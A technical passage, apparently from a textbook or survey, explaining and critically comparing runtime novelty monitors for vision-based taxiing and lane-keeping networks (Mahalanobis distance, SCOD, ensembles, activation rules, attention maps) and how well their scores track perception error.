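The covariance matrix records how much each unit varies and which units vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations that are rare in the training images.

Suppose the layer has two units, one responding to the near part of the painted centerline and the other to the far part. On the training images each averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Both rise and fall with the light, so their correlation is 0.8. If a new image deviates from the two means by a and b, the formula becomes

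s = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

Image A, in bright sun, produces activations of 7 and 7. Image B, in which something covers the far part of the line, produces 7 and 3. Both are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the mean. The Mahalanobis score is 4.4 for A and 40 for B, because the training images often produced two strong activations and almost never produced one strong and one weak.

Real layers have more units, which makes the covariance matrix Σ harder to estimate. For a layer of 100 units, it has 5,050 distinct entries. If a unit hardly varied in training, the inverse of Σ weights it so heavily that a tiny change in its value can dominate the score. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ limits this effect.

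The single mean is a more serious problem for a regression network. A classifier can have one mean per class, but a taxiing network's activations shift continuously as the aircraft moves from one side of the runway to the other. If these activations trace a curve, the mean may lie inside the curve, away from all the training images, and an image with activations there would score close to zero. Engineers could compute a separate mean for each range of cross-track error and use the network's estimate to choose the range, but a wrong estimate would select the wrong mean.

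The *nearest-neighbour* score is the distance from h(x) to the closest stored training vector, rather than to the mean. Using the k-th closest vector instead prevents one odd training image from making a whole region look normal. The score can fit training vectors that lie along a curve of any shape, but the monitor has to store every vector. For 30,000 images and 512 features, that is about 15 million numbers, or 60 MB, which is manageable. Plain distance treats all units alike, so the designer usually rescales them first.

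An *activation box* takes even less compute. It stores the lowest and highest value of each unit over the training images, and the monitor raises an alarm when any unit's value falls outside its range.

*Radial-basis-function* (RBF) networks, which researchers have tried on lane-following cars, build the distance into the driving network itself. A layer of prototypes cⱼ replaces an ordinary layer near the output, and each prototype responds according to

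φⱼ(x) = exp(−‖h(x) − cⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The response is 1 when the activations match the prototype and falls towards 0 as their distance from it grows. One minus the largest response is a novelty score. The table shows the results of all these methods for images A and B, assuming stored training vectors at (4, 4), (5, 5.5) and (6.5, 6), RBF prototypes at (4, 4) and (6, 6) with σ = 1, and a box that runs from 2 to 8 for each unit.

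| Score | Image A (7, 7) | Image B (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the mean | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 4.4 | 40 |
| Distance to the nearest stored vector | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| One minus the largest RBF response | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Activation box | inside | inside |

The box misses image B because each activation is ordinary on its own. The RBF score works, but it requires engineers to change and retrain the network they want to guard. If the output is a plain weighted sum of the responses, it shrinks to zero on an image far from every prototype, and a taxiing controller would treat 0 m and 0 degrees as an aircraft perfectly placed on the centerline. Dividing by the sum of the responses prevents this.

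None of these distances can detect an unfamiliar image that produces familiar activations. Training on position and heading does not require the network to preserve anything else about the image, so a strange scene can end up at (5, 5) like an ordinary one, and the estimates will then look ordinary too. An earlier layer preserves more of the image, including the lamps and traffic signs that caused problems for the autoencoder, so choosing a layer requires experiments.

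### SCOD

*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD, a method that uses the network's weights instead of one layer's activations. SCOD works on an already trained network without changing its weights. The paper tests it on TaxiNet, among other networks.

The version of TaxiNet in these tests is a ResNet18, a standard image network, with its last layer replaced to give the two estimates. It has 11,177,538 weights, too many for a few tens of thousands of training images to determine, so the weights can be changed in many ways that would leave the estimates on those images almost exactly as they are. SCOD measures how much such changes would alter the estimate on a new image. If they would alter it a lot, the training data did not determine what the network should output for that image.

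Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output on image x with respect to its weights. To first order, a small weight change dw changes that output by g(x)·dw. If dw is perpendicular to the gradients of all the training images, then to first order the outputs on those images do not change.

The *Fisher information matrix* collects the training gradients. For a network with one output that engineers trained on squared error, it is

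F = (1/M) Σᵢ g(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)ᵀ

where M is the number of training images. Its eigenvectors uⱼ are directions in the space of weights, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the average of (uⱼ·g)² over the training images. A large λⱼ means that moving the weights along uⱼ would change the training outputs a great deal, so the data hold the weights firmly in that direction. Most eigenvalues are close to zero.

SCOD then treats the trained weights as uncertain. Before training, each weight could vary with standard deviation ε. After training, the uncertainty shrinks in the directions with large eigenvalues and stays near ε in the others. (This is the *Laplace approximation*, a Gaussian fitted around the trained weights.) The score is the expected change in the network's output when the weights vary within this uncertainty. Other methods estimate that kind of quantity by drawing random weights and running the network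 again for each draw. Here it has an exact formula, which for one output is

Unc(x) = ε² [ ‖g‖² − Σⱼ (λⱼ / (λⱼ + 1/(2Mε²))) (uⱼ·g)² ]

The first term is the squared length of the new image's gradient. The sum subtracts the part due to directions familiar from training, leaving the part due to unfamiliar directions.

In an example network with three weights, M = 100 and ε = 1, so 1/(2Mε²) is 0.005. The training images have eigenvalues of 4 and 1 along the first two weights and 0 along the third, because the third weight never affected a training output. An image with gradient (2, 1, 0) scores 5 − 3.995 − 0.995 = 0.01. An image with gradient (2, 1, 1) scores 6 − 4.99 = 1.01, which is about 100 times as high, although its gradient is only about 10% longer.

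TaxiNet has two outputs, so each image has two gradients. SCOD divides each gradient by the standard deviation assumed for its output, which puts metres and radians on a common scale, then adds the two contributions.

#### Compressing the matrix

For 11 million weights, F would have about 10¹⁴ entries and take up about 500 terabytes at four bytes each. Storing only the gradients for 30,000 images would take nearly 3 terabytes. SCOD avoids storing either because a direction with λⱼ far below 1/(2Mε²) subtracts almost nothing from the score, so the monitor can leave it out. SCOD needs to find only the few directions with the largest eigenvalues.

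Sharma and colleagues do this by *matrix sketching*. Multiplying a matrix by random vectors gives results that lean towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, because the matrix stretches those directions most. A modest number of these products is therefore enough to recover those eigenvectors.

1. Draw two random sketching matrices, with T rows between them and one column per weight.
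2. For each training image, run the network forward, then backward once per output to get the gradients.
3. Multiply the gradients by the sketching matrices and add the result to a running total. The total has T × N numbers for N weights, however many images there are.
4. After one pass through the data, compute the top k eigenvectors and eigenvalues from the total.

Random sign flips, a cosine transform and a random choice of rows replace full random matrices, so the sketching matrices take up very little memory. The theory suggests T = 6k + 4. For TaxiNet, graphics memory limited T to 46 and k to 7, so the monitor compares each new gradient with seven directions out of 11 million. It still has to store 78 million numbers, roughly 310 MB.

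Leaving out directions removes subtractions, so it can only raise the score. Sharma and colleagues consider this the safer error. The benefit is limited, though, because the scores of normal images also rise, and the alarm threshold will rise with them. In their tests on rotated digits, a larger k separated normal and novel images better, with diminishing returns, and ε hardly mattered unless it was very small.

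#### Cost, and the link to Mahalanobis distance

The offline pass took under 30 minutes for 30,000 X-Plane images, although the paper's main text gives the size of the TaxiNet set as 50,000. At run time, each image needs one forward pass, two backward passes and the multiplication by the stored directions. On a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 2070 graphics card, this took 18.1 ms, compared with 2.1 ms for TaxiNet alone. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 9 cm in 18.1 ms.

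Using gradients from only the last 15% of the layers cut the time to 7.3 ms, freed enough memory for 20 directions, and often improved detection. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the first layers contain generic filters that suit most images, so gradients from those layers are of little use for detecting novelty. With an image classifier, they also found that the best number of layers to include depended on which unfamiliar images they tested.

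In the final linear layer, the gradient of an output with respect to the weights is the activation vector h(x), with a 1 appended for the bias term. If SCOD uses only that layer and keeps all the directions, its score is a rescaled version of the previous section's Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, apart from a small correction that depends on ε. Statisticians call this quantity *leverage*. Including more layers adds information about how the network arrived at those activations.

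SCOD's formula gives it two weaknesses. First, training images that do not show where the aircraft is, such as those with hidden markings, would get low scores because their gradients are familiar, even though the network's averaged estimate is wrong for them. Second, dark frames could get low scores. The gradient of a weight is the activation feeding into it times the sensitivity of the output to the unit it feeds, so weak activations throughout the network could shorten the gradient. The bias terms limit this effect, and darkening test images in steps, as with the autoencoder, would show how much of it remains.

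### Disagreement between several networks

Studies of novelty scores usually include an *ensemble* for comparison. Engineers train several copies of the network on the same images, each from different random starting weights and with the images in a different order. Each copy then estimates the position, and the score is the variance of the estimates. For five networks with estimates y₁ to y₅ and mean ȳ, it is

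V = (1/5) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here are three invented images, all from an aircraft 2 m to the side of the centerline.

| Image | Five estimates (m) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| Heavy rain | −1.0, 0.5, 2.0, 3.5, 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Shadow that looks like the centerline | −1.1, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0, −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.004 |

The rain raises the variance by a factor of about a thousand, even though the mean prediction is exactly right. The shadow image has the same variance as the clear image, but all five networks are off by 3 m and the aircraft would steer away from the line.

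The variance is computed without comparing the image to the training images. It is often high on novel images because training pulls the networks towards the same answers on images like the ones they trained on but lets them diverge on others. The networks can still agree on a novel image. Copies with the same layers and training images can learn the same shortcut, and if the outputs saturate at the edge of the safe range, five networks that all overshoot will give the same output. The networks can also disagree on familiar images if the training answers were noisy or that kind of image was rare.

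Sharma and colleagues add the variances of the outputs, so when there are two outputs, they should share a scale. Otherwise, a standard deviation of 2 m contributes 4 to the sum while one of 5 degrees, in radians, contributes less than 0.01, and the ensemble would effectively monitor position alone.

An ensemble's running time depends heavily on the size of its networks. On the 2021 TaxiNet, five networks took 30.8 ms per image, about 14 times as long as one, so some of that time must be overhead in the code. Grewal and colleagues ran five copies of DAVE-2, a far smaller network at 4.7 MB each, in 2.5 ms on an ordinary processor, and fifty in 17.7 ms. They trained 138 models to build ensembles of 2 to 120 members.

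*Monte Carlo dropout* gets its variance from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and leaving it on at run time gives a slightly different estimate on every pass. The method needs dropout layers, so Grewal and colleagues added one between each pair of DAVE-2's layers and retrained the network. Versions with a dropout rate above 40% could not complete a lap. The best version used a rate of 5% and 32 passes per image. It took 13.6 ms, more than five times as long as the five-network ensemble, but used less memory than fifty networks (635 MB against 1.37 GB).

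### Rules on activations

The scores so far use only images that engineers regard as normal. If engineers also have images on which the network fails, and know the position for each image, they can look for activation patterns associated with failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues used a tool called Prophecy to do this for Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023).

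They ran 5,554 images through the network and recorded the activations of its last three hidden layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 units. They labeled an image a failure if the perception error exceeded 1 m in position or 5 degrees in heading. A decision-tree algorithm then searched for thresholds on individual units that separate failures from the other images. Each path through the tree that ends only in failures becomes a rule, and the rule's *support* is the number of images it covers.

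One rule has eight conditions, and all 755 images that met them had an excessive error. The output of the rule's units levels off at −1 for strongly negative input, so a condition such as "unit 85 of the first layer is at most −0.998" means that the unit is fully off. The rule requires two first-layer units to be off, two others to be at least slightly on, and its remaining units to stay within certain limits.

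Checking such a rule takes a few comparisons on values the network already computes. Păsăreanu and colleagues kept the rules with enough support and applied them to 11,108 images, rejecting 1,983 (18%). On the remaining images, the mean position error fell from 1.185 m to 1.07 m and the mean heading error from 7.86 to 6.39 degrees.

The rejected images had clearly larger errors than the others, with means of about 1.7 m and 14.6 degrees, calculated back from the averages. But the images that passed also had mean errors above the limits that defined a failure, so the rules missed many failures.

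After a rejection, the proposed system reads the camera again, and stops the aircraft if ten readings in a row fail. The analysis gives each reading the same 82% chance of passing, which makes ten failures in a row extremely unlikely. But successive frames from a slow aircraft look alike, so when one fails, the next is likely to fail too. Stops would then be much more common than calculated.

Rules for failure can also miss novel images. They describe failures in the images that engineers collected, so an entirely new kind of image may match none of them and pass. Rules for correct behaviour, with an alarm for every image that matches none, would come closer to a novelty monitor, and Păsăreanu and colleagues mention them as an option. They chose rules partly because they had no access to the training images, and because the network was a regression model with a type of unit that prevented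 the use of several ready-made checks.

*Prophecy* (2025) describes the tool itself, which has separate commands to extract rules, try to prove them and monitor a running network. In its worked example, a digit classifier, rules can depend on whether a unit is on or off as well as on its value. Dario and colleagues object to the whole approach because a safety engineer cannot tell what is wrong from conditions on neuron values. For example, "Unit 85 is off" does not indicate whether the cause was a shadow, rain or a hidden line.

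### Attention maps

An *attention map* gives each pixel of an image a value for how strongly the network's output depends on it. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) turns these maps into a score for DAVE-2, partly to detect faults that an autoencoder cannot, such as those of a poorly trained steering network driving on familiar images.

The basic map is the gradient of the steering angle with respect to the pixels, ∂f/∂x. SCOD also uses a gradient, but with respect to the weights. Pixel gradients fluctuate sharply, so ThirdEye uses SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 20 copies of the image with random noise added. On an ordinary road, the strong values cluster on the lane edges. Shortly before one failure, many of them had moved to the background.

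Stocco and colleagues try three ways to reduce a map to one number:

- the average of all its values;
- the average change of its values since the previous frame;
- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving, with a code of only two numbers.

The averages lose information about where the attention lies. If a row of four pixels has map values (0, 0.8, 0.8, 0) and the attention moves to the edges, giving (0.8, 0, 0, 0.8), the average is still 0.4. The average change, as the paper prints the formula, is the signed difference between the two maps averaged over pixels. Here it is 0, because the gains at the edges cancel the losses in the middle. With absolute differences it would be 0.8. The paper fits the scores with a distribution that allows only positive numbers, so the program probably takes absolute values, but anyone reimplementing it should check. The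 paper is also unclear about which way the plain average should move, since it predicts lower values during bad driving but raises the alarm when the score is above the threshold.

ThirdEye detected faulty networks in tests on deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2, with a threshold set on a sound version driving in sunshine. Engineers who have only one network, with an unnoticed training fault, would set the threshold on that network's own maps. The fault would already count as normal there, so the monitor could miss it.

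Computing the maps is slow. Grewal and colleagues found ThirdEye to be 105 times slower than their ensembles. If that comparison is with the five-network ensemble, ThirdEye takes about a quarter of a second per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 3.5 m.

The earlier *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a student network that predicts the size of the steering error made by PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, from PilotNet's attention map. An error above five degrees counts as unsafe. The student's predictions were better from attention maps than from camera images. Like the rules on TaxiNet, this method learns from recorded errors, and its output is in degrees, which makes a threshold easy to interpret. It is unclear how the method behaves on kinds of failure missing from those records, since the input would be unfamiliar to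 the student too.

### What each monitor needs

The table compares the families. The timings come from different machines and networks, so only those from the same study are comparable.

| Monitor | What engineers need | Time per image | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoder | training images, a second network | 12.8 ms (SelfOracle, processor only) | faults of the driving network on familiar images |
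| Activation distance | activations, training images | one pass plus a little arithmetic | strange images with ordinary activations |
| SCOD | weights, gradients, one pass over the training images | 18.1 ms, or 7.3 ms for the last layers (TaxiNet, graphics card) | ambiguous images that were in the training set |
| Ensemble of five | training images and settings, five rounds of training | 30.8 ms (TaxiNet, graphics card); 2.5 ms (DAVE-2, processor only) | mistakes that all the networks share |
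| Activation rules | activations, images with known perception error | one pass plus a few comparisons | new kinds of failure |
| Attention maps | gradients, images from normal driving | 105 times the ensembles (DAVE-2, processor only) | errors that leave the map unchanged |

Access to the training images often limits the choice of monitor before accuracy is considered. A supplier may hand over a network without those images, as Boeing did with Fremont and colleagues, and the recipient then cannot train an ensemble of the same network. SCOD and the distance scores can still run on substitute images, recorded in the simulator under conditions that the supplier vouches for. However, they then measure novelty relative to the substitutes, so an image from the original training set may look novel. Rules need only new images with known positions, which X-Plane provides without manual labeling.

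Memory use can matter more than running time on an aircraft's computer, but the published memory figures reflect the implementations as much as the methods. In tests by Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle used 27.6 GB and ThirdEye 7.3 GB, far more than an autoencoder or a gradient calculation should need for such small images.

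## Checking whether the score follows the size of the error

The math behind autoencoders and SCOD does not guarantee that the novelty score rises with the perception error, so a designer has to measure the relationship on labeled images. This does not require a moving vehicle.

1. Collect images that played no part in training, from the conditions the vehicle will meet and from some it should never meet.
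2. For each frame, record the score, the network's estimates, the true position and heading, and the conditions, such as time of day, weather and place on the runway.
3. Turn the position and heading errors into one number.
4. Test the ranking, which means checking whether the score rises as the error rises.
5. Test the separation, which means checking whether frames with intolerable errors score higher than the rest.
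6. Repeat both tests within each condition.

Neighbouring frames look alike, so 1,000 frames from one drive are much weaker evidence than 1,000 frames from many drives. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole drives, not single frames.

### One scale for two outputs

Position errors are in metres and heading errors in degrees, so they can't simply be added. Dividing each by the largest error the system can tolerate removes the units. With a tolerance of 1.3 m and 7 degrees, the *normalised error* of a frame is the larger of the two ratios:

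r = max( |e_p| / 1.3 , |e_θ| / 7 )

Here e_p is the error in the position estimate, e_θ is the error in the heading estimate, and r is the larger of the ratios |e_p|/1.3 m and |e_θ|/7°. A frame is faulty when r exceeds 1. An estimate that is off by 0.65 m and 5.6° has ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, so r = 0.8 and the frame is acceptable. An estimate that is off by 2.6 m with a perfect heading has r = 2, so the frame is faulty. The test comes from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, with 1/1.3 and 1/7 on the diagonal of the matrix A and α = 1.

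Taking the larger ratio stops a good estimate of one quantity from hiding a bad estimate of the other. Averaging ratios of 2 and 0 would give 1, which would make the 2.6 m error look borderline.

The choice of tolerance also determines which frames count as faults. The study that extracted activation rules from Boeing's network used 1 m and 5 degrees, so an error of 1.2 m and 6 degrees counts as a fault in that study but is acceptable under the tolerance used here. For this reason alone, fault rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

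Position and heading errors with equal ratios also affect the steering differently. Under the Stanford taxiing controller, a position error of 1.3 m changes the command by about 1 degree, while a heading error of 7 degrees changes it by about 3. If the errors persisted, the first would hold the aircraft 1.3 m from the centerline and the second about 4.2 m from it. A heading limit of about 2.2 degrees would match the steering effect of the position limit. A designer could instead score the error in the steering command itself, but position and heading errors of opposite sign can cancel, and the score changes whenever someone retunes the controller.

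### When the label is a steering angle

For a lane-keeping network that outputs a steering angle, the label is the angle the human driver chose at that moment, so part of the error is a difference in driving style. At a fork, a network that steers right when the driver went left has a large error, though both roads may be fine. A driver who turns the wheel half a second early creates an error on every frame as the car enters the bend. If the network has steered the car somewhere the driver never went, those frames have no label.

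Pomerleau measured steering error as a difference in turn curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. An advantage of this measure is that designers can use it to estimate how far the car moves sideways, since a curvature error Δκ that lasts for a distance d moves it by roughly ½ Δκ d². For example, driving straight on where the road bends with a radius of 100 m is an error of 0.01 per metre, which puts the car 0.5 m off after 10 m and 2 m off after 20 m.

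The room in the lane and the time needed to react can then determine a tolerance. With 0.5 m to spare and one second to react, the limit is 0.04 per metre at 5 m/s but only about 0.006 at 30 mph. So one fixed limit on steering error, such as the five degrees in the PilotNet study, cannot suit every speed. The conversion doesn't remove the label's limitation, though, because it still measures how far the car would depart from the driver's path, which may not be the only good one.

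### Ranking and separation

The usual measure of ranking is *Spearman's rank correlation*. Replace each score by its rank among the scores and each error by its rank among the errors, and let d be the difference between the two ranks of a frame. For n frames without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n (n² − 1) )

Rank correlation is 1 if the score puts the frames in exactly the order of their errors, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Unlike ordinary correlation, it doesn't depend on a straight-line relation, so it suits novelty scores, which often have arbitrary units and can jump by a factor of a hundred.

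The usual measure of separation is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of faulty frames that raise an alarm against the share of acceptable frames that do, at each alarm threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty frame scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

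The six frames below are invented.

| Frame | Score | Normalised error | Faulty at a bound of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | no |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | no |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | no |
| D | 4 | 2.0 | yes |
| E | 5 | 1.2 | yes |
| F | 6 | 1.1 | yes |

Every faulty frame scores higher than every acceptable one, so the AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold of 3.5 gives no misses and no false alarms. The error ranks are 1, 3, 2, 6, 5 and 4, and the squared rank differences add up to 10, so the rank correlation between score and error across all six frames is 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. Among the three faulty frames, however, the rank correlation is −1, because the score falls as the error grows.

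Good detection shows only that the score sorts frames into two groups at one particular bound, not that it measures the size of the error. The overall correlation of 0.71 comes largely from the gap between the groups, so it helps to compute the correlation again among the faulty frames alone.

The AUROC also depends on the error bound. If the controller could tolerate a normalised error of 1.5, only frame D would be faulty. Frame D has a higher score than three of the five other frames, so the AUROC would drop to 0.6 even though the scores and the network are the same. A paper that reports an AUROC at one bound has therefore tested the monitor only at that bound.

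*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* uses its monitor only to trigger a fallback, and its safety guarantee holds whatever the correlation between score and error. The proof treats all errors beyond the bound alike, however severe. But a poor score reduces performance, because the calibrated monitor has to stop the vehicle more often to maintain the guarantee.

The size of the error matters in two other situations. The first is when a system adjusts its behavior according to the score, as Pomerleau's vehicle did when it slowed down for high scores. That vehicle would drive faster on frame D than on frame F, although the error on D is nearly twice as large. The second is when false alarms elsewhere lead the designer to raise the threshold. If it goes from 3.5 to 4.5, the first fault the monitor misses is the one with the largest error.

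### The correlation on ALVINN's road

Pomerleau measured the correlation between score and error on a quarter mile of road that began as a single lane, like the road the network had trained on, and became a two-lane street. At each point he compared the network's steering with a person's, and plotted that error beside the reconstruction error, 1 − ρ(I, R). The correlation coefficient was 0.92, so a linear fit would account for about 85% of the variation in steering error. He concluded that reconstruction error can estimate both "the likelihood and magnitude" of the network's errors.

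This is better evidence on size than an AUROC would be, but the coefficient makes it look stronger than it is. The road has a familiar stretch and an unfamiliar one, and both curves are higher on the unfamiliar one, so a score that only told one-lane from two-lane road would already correlate well with the error. Pomerleau calls the curves nearly identical, which suggests that they also match within each stretch, but he gives a single coefficient for the whole drive. The evidence also comes from only one drive with one network.

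The 0.92 also can't be carried over to a monitor with a separate autoencoder, because ALVINN rebuilt the image from its own steering units.

### SCOD and the taxiing images

In the SCOD taxiing experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained their version of TaxiNet on X-Plane images taken in clear weather at 9 am, then tested it on images from cloudy conditions, the afternoon and the evening. Their main result is the AUROC for telling the two sets of images apart. They ran the same test on two other regression problems. One network learned to predict the quality of red wines, with white wines as the novel inputs. The other learned to predict the angle of a rotated handwritten 2, with other angles and other digits as the novel inputs.

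| Method | TaxiNet | Wine | Rotated digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOD, all layers | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.909 |
| SCOD, last layers only | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.952 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.000 | 0.870 | 0.788 |
| KFAC Laplace | 0.994 | 0.945 | 0.779 |
| Local Ensembles | 0.842 | 0.933 | 0.677 |

(KFAC Laplace and Local Ensembles are rival methods that also work from the curvature of a trained network. Despite its name, Local Ensembles uses only one network.)

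These figures measure only dataset membership. Flagging a cloudy image counts as a correct detection even if TaxiNet's estimate on it was perfect. Likewise, the wine figures don't show whether the network misjudged any white wine. Sharma and colleagues report margins of error of 0.003 or less for TaxiNet, but these come from resampling the test images, so they apply to more images of the same weather and hours, not to kinds of weather that nobody simulated.

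Membership in the training distribution can be a good proxy for error when the shift is harsh. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* shows 20 simulated runs of a taxiing network trained on clear mornings. Its estimates were usable until rain began at 20 seconds, when they degraded immediately in every run. In data like these, labeling frames by weather or by error gives almost the same result. The two labels differ more when the shift is milder.

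In an appendix to the SCOD paper, Sharma and colleagues labelled frames by TaxiNet's error. They built a set of images from a whole clear day, morning and afternoon, so that part of it resembled the training data. The afternoon images are just as bright and differ mainly in their shadows. The researchers counted a frame as out-of-distribution if TaxiNet's error exceeded 0.5 in Mahalanobis distance, which here scales the error in each output by the spread assumed for that output. The threshold in metres therefore depends on the assumed spread.

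SCOD performed similarly to the ensemble and better than the other methods that work on an already trained network. Sharma and colleagues show these results in a chart, describe the AUROC as very high, and say that SCOD "almost perfectly characterizes" the network's domain of competency. This test is much closer than the headline test to what a taxiing monitor needs.

The test still has a gap, for the same reason as on ALVINN's road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the day set held 1,000 morning frames, all accurate, and 1,000 afternoon frames, 900 of them faulty. A score that only separated morning from afternoon would reach an AUROC of 0.95 against the error labels, without indicating which afternoon frames were faulty. An AUROC computed on the afternoon frames alone would show whether the score separates the faulty ones from the accurate ones. The labels also record only whether the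 error passes one threshold, so the test doesn't measure whether the score ranks faulty frames by the size of their error.

### Dropout uncertainty on two TaxiNets

Byun and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, wanted to save labeling effort by looking first at the images on which a network was most likely to fail. This amounts to checking a score against error frame by frame, which they did on two taxiing networks. An industrial partner supplied the networks' structures, and the researchers trained both on 40,000 X-Plane images of one runway with varied positions, angles and weather.

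Their score was the variance of the estimates under Monte Carlo dropout, with 10 or 100 passes per image. This score measures uncertainty rather than novelty, although engineers use both kinds for the same job. On digit classifiers, they also tried a score based on the distance between activation patterns. It compares the distance to examples of the predicted class with the distance to examples of another class, so it has no direct meaning for a network with continuous outputs, and there is no TaxiNet result for it.

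The position and heading outputs both ran from −1 to 1. A frame was faulty if the average of its two absolute errors exceeded 0.25, so a frame with a position error of 0.45 and no heading error was not counted as faulty. If the position range stood for 10 m on either side of the centerline, that would be an error of 4.5 m.

Byun and colleagues sorted the test images by score, plotted the running count of faulty images down the list, and divided the area under that curve by the area for a perfect ordering. A random ordering would score about 51 or 52 out of 100 on these test sets. The last column of the table converts their measure to AUROC, using the share of faulty images in each test set.

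| Network | Faulty test images | Ordering score, 10 passes | Ordering score, 100 passes | Equivalent AUROC, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.3% | 82.8 | 86.2 | about 0.86 |
| SimpleNet | 9.5% | 74.9 | 77.6 | about 0.76 |

The score carries information about error on taxiing images, but its AUROC is well below the near-perfect values from the weather tests. An AUROC of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen acceptable image scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one about one time in four.

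The score also worked less well on the worse network. Byun and colleagues saw the same pattern across their four networks for classifying digits, and suspect that the test images had shifted away from the training images and that this affected some networks more than others. Two taxiing networks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would be a problem if it held, because a network that makes more mistakes needs a monitor more. Like the SCOD appendix, the experiment separated faulty frames from the others and didn't test whether the score grew with the error.

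### The landing study

Dario and colleagues also scored their monitors against the network's mistakes. Their network is a detector, not a regression network, and draws a box around the runway in images of a landing approach. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, drew a box where there was no runway, or drew a box whose overlap with the true one (the shared area divided by the combined area) was below 0.7. They used the overlap only to call an image right or wrong, so a box with an overlap of 0.69 counts the same as no box at all.

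They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. One of their monitors uses only the image, computing its brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. Another is an activation box on the network's last internal values, built only from correct detections.

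Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all images. The table converts these into the share of images the network got wrong, and the share it got right, that each monitor rejected. A useful monitor rejects a much larger share of the wrong ones. The last four rows are for artificially damaged versions of the same test images.

| Test images | Network wrong | Image properties: wrong / correct images rejected | Activation box: wrong / correct images rejected |
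|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Slight noise | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

On the undamaged images, the monitor of image properties was hardly better than chance. The activation box was clearly better. It rejected images the network got wrong more than twice as often as those it got right, but it still missed four out of five of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues added a third monitor that checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach the system was designed for. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the images the network got wrong and rejected 39% of those it got right. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

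### Novel images on which the network is accurate

Medium fog raised the network's error rate only from 20% to 26%, yet the monitor of image properties rejected more than three quarters of the images. Although the images were unusual, the monitor rejected those the network got right at nearly the same rate as those it got wrong. The mismatch was greatest with slight noise, where the monitor rejected nearly every image while the network was still correct on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections as a precaution because they consider such damage rare in practice, but fog isn't rare for an aircraft that has to taxi on foggy mornings.

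The same change can raise the error in one setting and lower it in another. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet performed much worse under stratus cloud than under a clear sky at 8 am, but that the reverse was true at 2 pm, because the clouds removed the shadows that confused it. A score that rose with cloud cover would therefore rise with the error in the morning but rise as the error fell in the afternoon. Averaged over the day, the score might show no correlation with the error, which would hide both effects. This is why step 6 of the procedure is to test within each condition.

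### Familiar-looking images on which the network errs

The opposite failure is more dangerous, since it produces no alarm. With medium frosted blur, the landing network was wrong on 39% of the images, but the monitor caught only 16% of these errors. The blur made the images novel in a way the score didn't measure, leaving the four image properties mostly in their normal range.

Under heavy noise, the activation box rejected 46% of the images that the network got right and 6% of those it got wrong, so an alarm was a sign that the network was correct. This is probably because the monitor checks the values behind each bounding box the network draws. If noise makes the network miss the runway altogether, there are no values to check and so no alarm. A taxiing network always outputs its two numbers, so this exact problem doesn't arise there, but a score that drops when the network's internal activations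 shrink has the same weakness.

Some failures occur on images that are not novel. In *PaRCE*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) tested whether a score could detect such failures in image classifiers. The score comes from an autoencoder whose encoder has the same structure as the classifier, so a poor reconstruction of an image should suggest that the classifier handles it poorly. They trained a classifier on pictures of the forest and grass in a park and used pictures taken around the park's pavilion as novel images. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing correctly classified images from novel images, and from familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

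| Score | Correct vs novel | Correct vs familiar but misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| PaRCE | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbour in activations | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Rescaled class probability | 0.56 | 0.87 |

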